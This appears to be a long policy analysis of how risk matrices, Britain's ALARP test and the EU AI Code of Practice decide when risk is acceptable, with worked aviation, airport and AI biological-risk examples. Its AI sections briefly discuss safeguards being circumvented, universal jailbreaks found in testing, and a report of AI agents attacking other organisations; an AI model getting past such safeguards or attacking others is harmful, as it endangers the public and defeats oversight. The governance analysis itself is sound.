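The review describes two occasions, two years apart, when both engines of an airliner shut down as it slowed on the runway during landing. No part had failed and the pilots had broken no rule. A system meant to protect against dangerous combinations of engine thrust had worked as designed, in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Analysts can place a hazard on a matrix only after they have thought of it, and the matrix does not help them look for interactions like this one.

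For complex systems, ICAO favours two methods that examine how the parts of an organisation and its equipment affect one another. One of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, deliberately does not quantify risk. It can reveal missing safeguards, but an organisation using it still needs another way to decide when the remaining risk is small enough.

### What a matrix is good for

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner whose defence of matrices ICAO recommends, accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He values them for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting complicated data concisely. In a separate reply to Cox, he objects that the only severity table in Cox's paper is poor and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of likelihood.

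He has a point that better definitions would reduce disagreements between users, but they do less to reduce range compression. Even a perfectly defined cell that spans a factor of ten along each axis contains risks that differ by up to a factor of 100.

The FAA uses risk matrices mainly so that offices with different methods can compare results and explain them to managers. Some offices use no matrix and instead compare the probability of a fatal accident with a limit. Others adjust the rating if a single failure would be enough to cause the accident, which neither axis of the matrix shows.

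A matrix also determines which risks must be escalated. When a risk falls in the red region, FAA staff must take it to a senior manager, regardless of their own opinion of it. The matrix can serve this purpose without ranking every pair of hazards correctly, as long as it rarely places a large risk in the green region.

However, Thomas and his co-authors found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions, and Cox had noted six years earlier that little research had rigorously tested whether they do. A matrix is easiest to defend as a quick way to decide which risks need a proper calculation and who must see them. It is a poor basis for deciding how to spend a budget or for declaring a whole operation safe.

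### Repairs

The simplest fix is to define each likelihood level numerically, so that analysts don't use the same word for different rates. One sample table in ICAO's 2023 guidance defines its middle likelihood level as about one event in 10,000 flights, which is once a week for the organisation in the example.

Logarithmic scales help most when both axes use them. If each column is a tenfold step in deaths and each row a tenfold step in likelihood, moving one column towards greater severity and one row towards lower likelihood leaves the expected deaths about the same. The boundaries between regions can then follow diagonal lines of roughly equal risk. The FAA uses a logarithmic scale only for likelihood.

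ICAO also suggests larger grids with five colours instead of three, and advises against three-by-three grids because too many risks end up in the uncertain middle. Extra colours separate risks more finely, but the top class still has no upper limit, and the matrix still doesn't add separate risks together.

The ARMS group scores events by the remaining barriers instead of by likelihood, and these scores can be added up. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, similarly argues that people should check whether critical safeguards are reliable instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. But an organisation first has to work out which barriers it has. The ARMS group's related method for predicting future risk also needs plenty of safety data, so ICAO considers it less useful for novel risks. The failure rates of barriers that depend on people are also hard to determine.

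### An AI matrix with an open top column

Suppose an AI developer copied ICAO's layout, described likelihood only in words, and made "thousands of deaths or more" its top severity class, in line with the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attack that kills 2,000 people would be in the same class as one that kills 2 million (see "How severity of harm is graded"). Teams could also interpret the likelihood terms differently. If one team used "very unlikely" for a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the smaller attack, and another used it for a 1 in 100 yearly chance of the larger, both risks would be in the same cell, although the expected deaths from the larger attack would be 100,000 times higher, compared with a factor of 900 in the aviation example.

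Harm from AI probably also follows the pattern that produces backward rankings, with many small misuses and very few disasters. If several developers each released several models with a "tolerable" risk of the same catastrophe, the combined risk might be intolerable, and no single developer's matrix would show it.

A graded severity scale and a range of yearly probabilities for each likelihood word would each fix part of this. The developer would then have to set the boundary between red and yellow. The FAA could look at decades of airline accidents before setting that boundary, but an AI developer would have to choose how many deaths a year to tolerate and defend the number.

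## How the ALARP test works

Under the ALARP test, an organisation weighs the cost of a safeguard against the risk it would remove, and must adopt the safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. A risk matrix can show that a hazard belongs in the middle region, but it does not include costs, so a manager cannot tell from it whether to buy one more safeguard. British courts and regulators developed the ALARP test for mines, factories and nuclear power stations. Parts of aviation have adopted it, but the FAA does not require it.

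### A mine roadway in 1949

The wording of the test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. The Coal Board objected to the expense of shoring up all its roadways, but it lost because only some of them needed shoring up and it had never weighed the risk against the cost of dealing with it.

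In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave the safeguard out only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A safeguard is therefore still required when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

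Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. Between these extremes, the organisation is expected to adopt the safeguard unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

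It makes sense to put the burden on the mine owner, who creates the risk and profits from the mine, while the miners bear most of the harm. The owner also has the records of rock falls and the price of props, which a miner's family would struggle to obtain. If the evidence is too poor to show whether a safeguard is worth its cost, the burden of proof means the owner has to install it.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the duty to employers across Britain, using the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE treats that phrase as equivalent to ALARP. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards came before the Act and was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case. This objection has more force against the word "gross", which comes from Asquith's judgment in Edwards, than against the burden of proof, which section 40 of the Act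 itself places on the accused.

### The limits above and below

HSE published a framework for deciding which nuclear risks to tolerate in 1988, and extended it to other industries in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a single person's chance of dying in a year, the framework has these limits:

| Region | Workers | Public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
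| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk to ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually no further action by the regulator |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. HSE applies the public limit to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

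An organisation cannot use ALARP to excuse a risk in the top region. If a company's workers each have a 1 in 500 chance of dying every year, the company cannot justify continuing by arguing that a safer process would cost too much. A draft of HSE's principles, made available by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2004), rules out such activities regardless of cost, without applying the gross disproportion test. HSE allows rare exceptions, such as firefighters who briefly face risks in the top region to save lives.

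HSE would not usually press for more safeguards below the lower limit of 1 in a million, but the legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable still applies there. For example, an employer that could halve a tiny risk by moving a sign should do so.

HSE usually calculates these risks for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. Otherwise an employer could cut each person's risk to a tenth by splitting a dangerous job among ten people, without reducing the expected number of deaths.

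HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. Nearly all of British industry is therefore in the region where the ALARP test determines how much safety is enough.

### A calculation for an airport's ground staff

Suppose 500 people load and refuel aircraft at a British airport, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being hit and killed by a vehicle. This risk is in the tolerable region. The airport is considering sensors that stop a vehicle when someone is in its path, and expects them to prevent 40 percent of these deaths.

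1. Without the sensors, the airport expects 500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 deaths a year. The sensors would prevent 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 of them, or one death every 50 years.
2. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. The yearly benefit is 0.02 × £2,264,000 = £45,280.
3. The sensors cost £130,000 a year, including installation and maintenance, and prevent £30,000 of damage to vehicles and aircraft. The net cost is £100,000.
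4. The cost is 100,000/45,280 = 2.2 times the benefit.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensors at step 4, because they cost more than they are worth. Under ALARP, the airport multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost:

maximum yearly cost = deaths prevented per year × value of a prevented fatality × disproportion factor

Neither the courts nor HSE has set a value for this factor. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give only the rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors used as a starting point, which date from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The table applies them to 0.02 deaths prevented a year.

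| Test | Factor | Maximum yearly cost | Sensors at £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | 1 | £45,280 | Not required |
| ALARP, low risk to the public | 2 | £90,560 | Not required |
| ALARP, workers | Up to 3 | £135,840 | Required at 3 |
| ALARP, high risk to the public | 10 | £452,800 | Required |

The airport has to buy the sensors at a factor of 3 but not at 2, so the words "up to" matter. Small changes to the estimates matter as much. If the chance of death were 1 in 20,000, the benefit would halve, and the airport wouldn't have to buy the sensors even at 3. If the sensors also prevented one injury a year that kept someone off work for a week or more, which HSE values at £45,600, the cost would be only 1.1 times the benefit. HSE therefore asks organisations to check whether changing their assumptions changes the answer, especially when they are arguing against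 a safeguard.

HSE also restricts what may count as a cost. An airport cannot base the cost on a luxury version of the sensors if a standard one would work as well, or argue that it is short of money. It has to subtract savings such as avoided damage. It does not have to subtract the value of a better reputation, or of lower insurance premiums unless the insurer ties the discount directly to the safeguard.

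When costs come early and benefits late, analysts discount both to today's values. HSE uses 3.5 percent a year for costs and in effect 1.5 percent for safety benefits, because people value safety more as they get richer. At 1.5 percent, a death prevented in 20 years counts for 74 percent of one prevented now, compared with 50 percent at the 3.5 percent rate.

### Good practice in place of a calculation

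Most organisations never do this arithmetic. In the great majority of cases, HSE inspectors compare an employer's safeguards with recognised good practice, such as approved codes, government guidance and technical standards. HSE assumes that the people who adopted a standard weighed cost against risk correctly at the time, so an employer who follows it does not have to weigh them again.

Good practice is a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. If it calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if someone uses it for only five minutes. An employer may choose another safeguard that works at least as well, but HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to fall below good practice, or as the only argument that a risk is ALARP. Employers therefore have much less reason to adjust a probability until an expensive safeguard appears unjustified.

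The test also depends on how quickly the standards improve. HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions and others, and does not include a safeguard merely because a few careful companies have adopted it. It also accepts that upgrading old equipment to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. An industry that is slow to agree on a better method can therefore keep meeting the test with the old one for some time.

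Where no good practice applies, as with a new technology, the organisation has to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles (see "Whether AI developers must reduce risk below the acceptance line" for AI). Even then, HSE often accepts a professional judgement without figures, for example when a cheap change would remove a large risk.

### Where aviation uses ALARP

In its guidance, ICAO applies ALARP to risks that remain in the middle region of the matrix after mitigation, and suggests cost-benefit analysis to help decide whether to reduce them further. An airline that has moved a risk from red to yellow must therefore still consider whether another safeguard is worthwhile. But the yellow region on ICAO's example grid has no equivalent of HSE's 1 in 1,000 limit, so two airlines may apply the test to quite different levels of risk.

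ALARP is compulsory in British military aviation. The Ministry of Defence's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) requires its equipment projects to identify hazards, assess the risks and reduce the remaining risk to ALARP. Each project must justify its method in a safety case, a documented argument that the equipment is safe enough for its intended use.

The FAA is less demanding. Under its order, reducing a medium risk to the lowest practicable level is only "desirable". When the FAA writes a rule for airlines or manufacturers, it uses the ordinary cost-benefit analysis of US rulemaking, in which the benefits have to justify the costs, with no disproportion factor.

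American rules are not necessarily laxer as a result. The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. HSE's figure multiplied by 3 is £6.8 million, or roughly $9 million. The FAA could therefore justify spending more on a safeguard per life saved than a British inspector could demand for a worker. The larger difference is that a British employer has a general duty to keep looking for further safeguards. The FAA makes its comparison when it writes a rule, and an airline that obeys the rule has no such duty.

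### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009).

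The aircraft had a safety case that was supposed to catch such dangers. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Ministry expected a safety case to show that the remaining risks were both tolerable and ALARP.

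The Review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. The project team signed the work off anyway, and later classed that hazard as tolerable. Nobody can justifiably claim that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable before working out how large it is and what else could reduce it. The Coal Board had made much the same mistake in 1949, but had not produced a document claiming that it had assessed the risk.

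Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, the statistical bound for failure-free flying rules out only rates above about one in 100,000 hours, which the FAA would class as frequent. The Nimrod had also been modified over those years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that a proper assessment would have found the risks these modifications introduced, including the one for mid-air refuelling, and that the paperwork took resources away from managing safety.

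ALARP did not cause these errors, but it is easy to claim on paper. A designer who claims a failure rate of one in a billion has to produce a number that others can check. Analysts may have written "ALARP" in a hazard log after a careful search for safeguards or after no search at all, so a reader has to ask which safeguards they rejected and why.

### Objections and replies

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines the value of a prevented fatality as the value of a small change in risk. Many people dislike putting a price on a life, but the Treasury argues that leaving this value out would amount to valuing safety at zero. HSE used a figure of £1 million in 2001, explaining that the average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 people paying £10 each would spend £1 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose death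 it would be. The Treasury adds that the values are not for emergencies, so a rescue search need not stop when its cost passes £2.3 million.

It is harder to tell whether the figure is right, because the British estimates rest largely on surveys of what people say they would pay, and the Treasury itself warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Official figures also differ slightly. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB* gives £2,411,659 for a road death in 2023 prices, about 7 percent more than HSE's figure for a death at work. But the disproportion factor can change the answer fivefold, so it is probably the best place to start when disputing an ALARP calculation.

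Economists object to having a factor at all. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* (Jones-Lee and Aven, 2011) notes that standard cost-benefit analysis approves a safeguard only if it costs no more than its benefits, whereas some regulators read ALARP as requiring safeguards that cost substantially more. The airport would spend £100,000 a year to prevent 0.02 deaths. If it could prevent deaths elsewhere at £2,264,000 each, the same money would prevent 0.044, more than twice as many. The usual reply is that the airport would not spend the money on safety elsewhere or give it to the people who load its aircraft. Another is that the factor allows for error in the estimated benefit, which often comes from someone who works for the company that would have to pay. Neither reply explains why the factor should be 3 instead of 2 or 6.

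Without a fixed factor, organisations apply the test differently. In 2025, Britain's rail regulator, ORR, found that the railway industry tested reasonable practicability inconsistently. A year later, ORR reported that the industry's safety body had updated its cost-benefit tool and launched an online course.

Another worry is that hindsight will distort the judgment. After a death, the missing safeguard looks cheap and the accident looks inevitable. If a vehicle kills one of the airport's loaders, a court may compare the £100,000 cost of sensors with the life lost, although before the accident the airport would have expected to spend £5 million for each death prevented. To guard against this, the law requires the owner to make the calculation at a time "anterior to the accident", in the words of the judgment that Bampton (2025) quotes. This protects an organisation that weighed the risk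 properly and was unlucky, but gives little help to one that only weighed it once lawyers were involved.

Individual risk also doesn't show how many people could die at once. HSE therefore treats an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose a chemical plant has 10,000 neighbours and a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 of them. The expected toll is 50/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year, so the average neighbour's risk is 1 in a million a year. That individual risk is low enough to border on broadly acceptable, even though the plant is at the limit for accidents that kill 50 people. HSE based this limit on what ministers had found just tolerable at a group of plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam. HSE takes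 public anger after a disaster into account when it designs regulations, but leaves it out of the comparison for a particular safeguard.

The arithmetic is least useful for very rare catastrophes. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 0.001 deaths a year, worth £2,264. Even with a factor of 10, the owner would have to spend at most £22,640 a year to prevent the accident entirely. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, that limit rises to about £2.3 million a year, and a hundredfold error in the estimated chance is quite possible for events this rare.

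HSE partly anticipates the problem. Where the likelihood is highly uncertain, it assumes that the event will happen and looks only at the consequences. It expects operators of major hazard sites to consider severe earthquakes that an ordinary employer could ignore, and it holds that society may refuse to accept some hazards however unlikely the harm. But if the owner assumes that the accident will happen, preventing it is worth £2.3 billion, which would justify almost any safeguard. The owner cannot set a budget from a range of £22,640 a year to £2.3 billion, so the decision again depends on good practice, where there is any, and on judgement.

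## How the EU Code has developers judge acceptability

Each signatory to the Code writes its own acceptance criteria for systemic risks, explains why they are adequate, and applies them before it goes ahead with a model. The Code has no numerical limits like those HSE publishes for the risk of death.

Developers must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, though each estimate can be a single word. They don't have to compare the result with a limit. They judge acceptability mainly by what the model can do, and may add the risk estimate to the criterion. The main provisions are Measures 3.3 and 3.4, on analysing a risk, and Measures 4.1 and 4.2, on accepting it.

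### Modelling and estimating the risk

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to harm. The developer starts from scenarios it has written for each systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes one in which someone with basic knowledge of biology follows a model's step-by-step guidance to develop a dangerous pathogen. The developer could estimate the probability of each step, as SaferAI does for ransomware, but the measure does not require it.

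Under Measure 3.4, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm. Samwald and colleagues allow it to express them as numerical ranges, as words in a matrix, or as one overall score. A single score loses the most information, because a "moderate" risk could be a fairly likely small harm or a very unlikely enormous one. The measure also doesn't specify a period or unit of exposure, so "unlikely" could mean unlikely in a year, over the model's lifetime, or each time somebody tries to misuse it.

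The methods behind the estimate must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond existing best practice. The same measure expressly allows qualitative estimates, which would give a developer a good answer if numerical methods improve and the AI Office argues that a one-word estimate no longer meets this standard.

### Tiers of capability

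Measure 4.1 introduces the systemic risk tier, the Code's version of a capability threshold. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must assess. A developer may use different criteria for any other systemic risk that tiers do not suit.

A tier must describe model capabilities and "may additionally" include the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. A developer could therefore define a tier partly by a yearly chance of attack above 1 in 10,000, but not by that figure alone. In aviation, by contrast, the one-in-a-billion target is a limit on likelihood and does not depend on how the aircraft works.

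METR's biological and chemical tier covers a model whose guidance "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts seeking a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR does not measure that increase, but presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as three models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4. The developers of those models had treated them, as a precaution, as possibly that dangerous. Better evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, could overturn the presumption.

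Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible, and often leave out outside factors such as who wants to attack. If the number of would-be attackers doubled, the risk would rise but the model would stay in the same tier. They add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when developers do not tie them to concrete harm scenarios. One argument for the tiers is that developers can test a model's abilities before release, while nobody has good data on the number of would-be attackers.

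Tiers must also be measurable, but developers still have some choice in how they measure. A model reaches METR's first tier for hacking when it can solve, half of the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and scored 18 models. Using the worst case instead of the average lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. A developer that used averages could therefore place a model in a lower tier than one that used the worst results. For harmful manipulation, METR left the tier blank in both its August and November 2025 drafts and told developers to define one themselves.

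The third condition is that the tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer's framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. This estimate may be a probability distribution, but it gives the chance of reaching a tier rather than the chance of harm.

The Code does not fix how far away the next tier must be. In August 2025, METR's tier for automated AI research started at projects that take an expert at least 8 hours. By November, METR had raised that minimum to 40 hours, though it also asked for stronger security at the new level. A developer could similarly raise a tier's threshold as its models approached it. The developer would have to record the change and the reasons for it in a changelog, so the AI Office would at least know about it.

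### Overall risk and the duty to justify

The developer must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. If four independent risks each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 250. Tiers cannot be combined this way, because tier 2 in biology and tier 1 in hacking have no sum.

METR notes that the Code requires developers to have a process for judging total risk but doesn't prescribe one. One example it lists is a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A developer that adopted such a limit would use likelihood itself as the criterion for acceptability. It would also have a limit on total risk, which aviation's risk matrices lack.

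Finally, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to justify how its use of the criteria ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For example, a developer whose rule is to filter biology questions once a model reaches tier 2 would have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable with the filters in place, as well as describe the rule.

METR's sample wording lists the evidence the developer will consider, including the "potential scale and probability of harm", and commits the developer to a structured process for comparing the model with the tiers and the safeguards. It does not state how much harm would be too much. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code, and in the November version it adds that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

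### Three kinds of error in the safety margin

When the developer applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of error.

- The sources of the risk may change. For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, which the Code calls "under-elicitation", or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
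- The safeguards may work less well than expected, because somebody circumvents, disables or subverts them.

The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no size or formula. METR's template repeats the three kinds of error almost word for word and leaves the size open too. A developer could widen the margin by lowering the score at which a tier begins, adding points to the model's result, or requiring stronger safeguards than the tier otherwise requires.

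The third kind of error is probably the hardest to allow for. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. Without an agreed method, a developer can promise a margin for failing safeguards but will struggle to show that it is wide enough.

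### Going ahead or holding back

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

The duty to hold back, add safeguards and reassess also applies if the developer can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. If the model is already on the market, the developer may have to withdraw or recall it. The FAA's order allows a senior manager to accept some red risks, but the measure has no such exception for unacceptable risks. The developer has less need for one, however, because it wrote the criterion itself.

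### A biological-risk case

Suppose a developer defines three risk tiers for biological weapons. A tier 1 model can explain published laboratory methods. A tier 2 model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and a tier 3 model can help experts as much as a state weapons programme would. The developer places a model in tier 2 once it scores 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and uses a harder test for tier 3.

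1. The new model scores 54 percent and comes nowhere near tier 3. On this result alone, it is in tier 1.
2. The developer adds a margin. Its earlier models gained up to 5 points when outsiders found better ways to prompt them, and it expects updates to add another 4 points before the next full assessment. The total is 54 + 5 + 4 = 63 percent, so it treats the model as tier 2.
3. For tier 2, its framework requires filters on biology questions, vetting of professional users, and 2,000 hours of testing without a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the filters on almost any question. To allow for attackers who are more persistent than its testers, the developer raises this to 3,000 hours.
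4. The testers find a universal jailbreak after 1,400 hours. The risk is not acceptable, so the developer holds the model back, improves the filters and starts again from the identification of risks.
5. In the second round, the testers find nothing in 3,000 hours. The developer judges the biological risk and the overall risk acceptable, writes its justification for the AI Office and releases the model.

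Before deciding, the developer also had to estimate the probability and severity of an attack. Suppose it rated the probability "unlikely" and the severity "high". If 100 people a year tried to misuse the model, 1 percent of them got past the safeguards and 1 in 1,000 of those carried out an attack, there would be one attack in 1,000 years. If the figures were instead 500 people, 2 percent and 1 in 200, there would be one attack in 20 years. The developer could call an attack in any given year "unlikely" in both cases, and its test results would be the same.

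The table shows where it could have used a more informative likelihood.

| Point in the process | Likelihood that could enter | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the risk | The chance that each step towards an attack succeeds | The paths to harm, without probabilities |
| Estimating the risk | The chance of an attack per year | A probability, which may be a word |
| Setting the tier | The chance of an attack once a model scores 60 percent | A measurable capability |
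| Adding the margin | The chance that the model's true ability is in tier 2 | An allowance for uncertainty, of no set size |
| Testing the safeguards | The chance that an attacker gets past them | Tests under attack, which consider the probability that the safeguards' effectiveness will change |
| Judging overall risk | The combined chance of any disaster | A method of the developer's choice |
| Deciding whether to proceed | The residual likelihood, compared with a limit | A finding that the risks are acceptable |

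Measure 4.1 requires the acceptance decision to "take into account" the information from the risk analysis, which includes the probability estimate, but it does not give the estimate any particular weight. A developer that considered the estimate and then based its decision on the tier and safeguards, as this one did, would arguably comply.

### Models that count as similarly safe

A developer can save some work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological risk but not for hacking. To qualify, the model must meet three conditions.

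- The developer foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences, for example in design or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reason to think that it has increased.

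A qualifying model does not need independent external evaluators for that risk, either before or after release. The developer must still explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

A model can serve as the reference if it has gone through the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the developer gave the AI Office a Model Report. It can also qualify if the developer put it on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases the developer must know the model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore become a reference even if nobody has shown, under the Code's procedure, that its risks are acceptable.

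This is quite different from a boundary based on accident data, like the FAA's, which drew on a long record of airline flights. Claude Opus 4 had been on the market for about seven weeks when the Code came out. Under the statistical bound for failure-free flying, even 18 months without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about two a year. If nobody has found "reasonable grounds" for concern about a rare disaster, that is mostly because they have had so little time to look.

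A reference model is not necessarily harmless, either. Claude Opus 4 meets the date condition, but it is also one of the models METR uses to mark its biological tier. If it qualified as a reference for biology, it would be because of its safeguards as much as its abilities, and a new model would need safeguards about as good.

Ziosi and colleagues cite a similar principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system may not add risk compared with the existing state of the art. They worry that shifting baselines in AI could hide a gradual rise in risk. The Code's route could allow this. If each of ten models served as the reference for the next, and each new model scored one point higher than its reference, the eleventh would score ten points above the first. The developer would have to fully assess each model before using it as a reference,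 but might never compare it with the first. A new frontier model will usually outperform the reference by too much to qualify, so the route probably matters most for smaller and cheaper models.

### Can a developer set its own test?

The main objection to this approach is that the developer writes the criterion it has to meet. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. In Martino Lena's view, nobody holds developers accountable for these choices or makes them disclose the choices as such.

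Airlines have some of the same freedom, since ICAO lets an organisation's management define the regions of its own matrix. But the regulator has checked the designs of the aircraft they fly against its own limit. Developers define their tiers without a comparable limit set by an outside body.

The duty to justify is a partial answer. A signatory has to give the AI Office a detailed argument that its risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The biological developer might write that its argument would fail if anybody published a universal jailbreak. Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, so Martino Lena's point about disclosure is too strong for them. But the Code never defines "acceptable", so the AI Office can check whether an argument is sound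 but has no published level of risk to compare it with.

Under the state-of-the-art requirement, a developer may not rely on outdated tests or frameworks (see "Whether AI developers must reduce risk below the acceptance line" for whether this requirement works like ALARP). But a developer could still use the best available methods to measure a risk and then tolerate a great deal of it.

In the Code's recital on the precautionary principle, signatories recognise the principle's importance where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The only consequence given is that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify systemic risks. The recital contains no instruction to reject a risk whose likelihood they cannot estimate.

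Review by the AI Office is the strongest reply, because the office could find a criterion too lax even if the developer had followed every measure in the Code. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act. The office is also acquiring the means to check developers' evidence. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI.

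There is no public sign that the AI Office has rejected any developer's acceptance criteria, and its known actions so far have concerned other matters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office's first requests for information, in August 2026, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the Office sent requests to the two companies about their agents' attacks on other organisations after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

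There is also little guidance on those criteria. In their statement with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to issue guidance continuously and suggested reviewing the Code about every two years. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets in detail the commitment on who is responsible for risk. No equivalent on risk acceptance seems to exist.

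Outside experts have proposed some of the missing detail. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published the same month, finds that developers have "considerable discretion" and that their biological evaluations are hard to compare. It recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a named response, report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks, and assess versions for vetted users, which may have weaker safeguards than the public ones. These steps would make it easier to see when one company tolerates more risk than another, but they would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

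In September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Without a numerical limit, the Commission could probably justify a recall most easily if the developer had failed its own criterion, for example if the AI Office's biological tests put a model in tier 2 after the developer had released it as tier 1.

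## How developers' own frameworks decide whether to proceed

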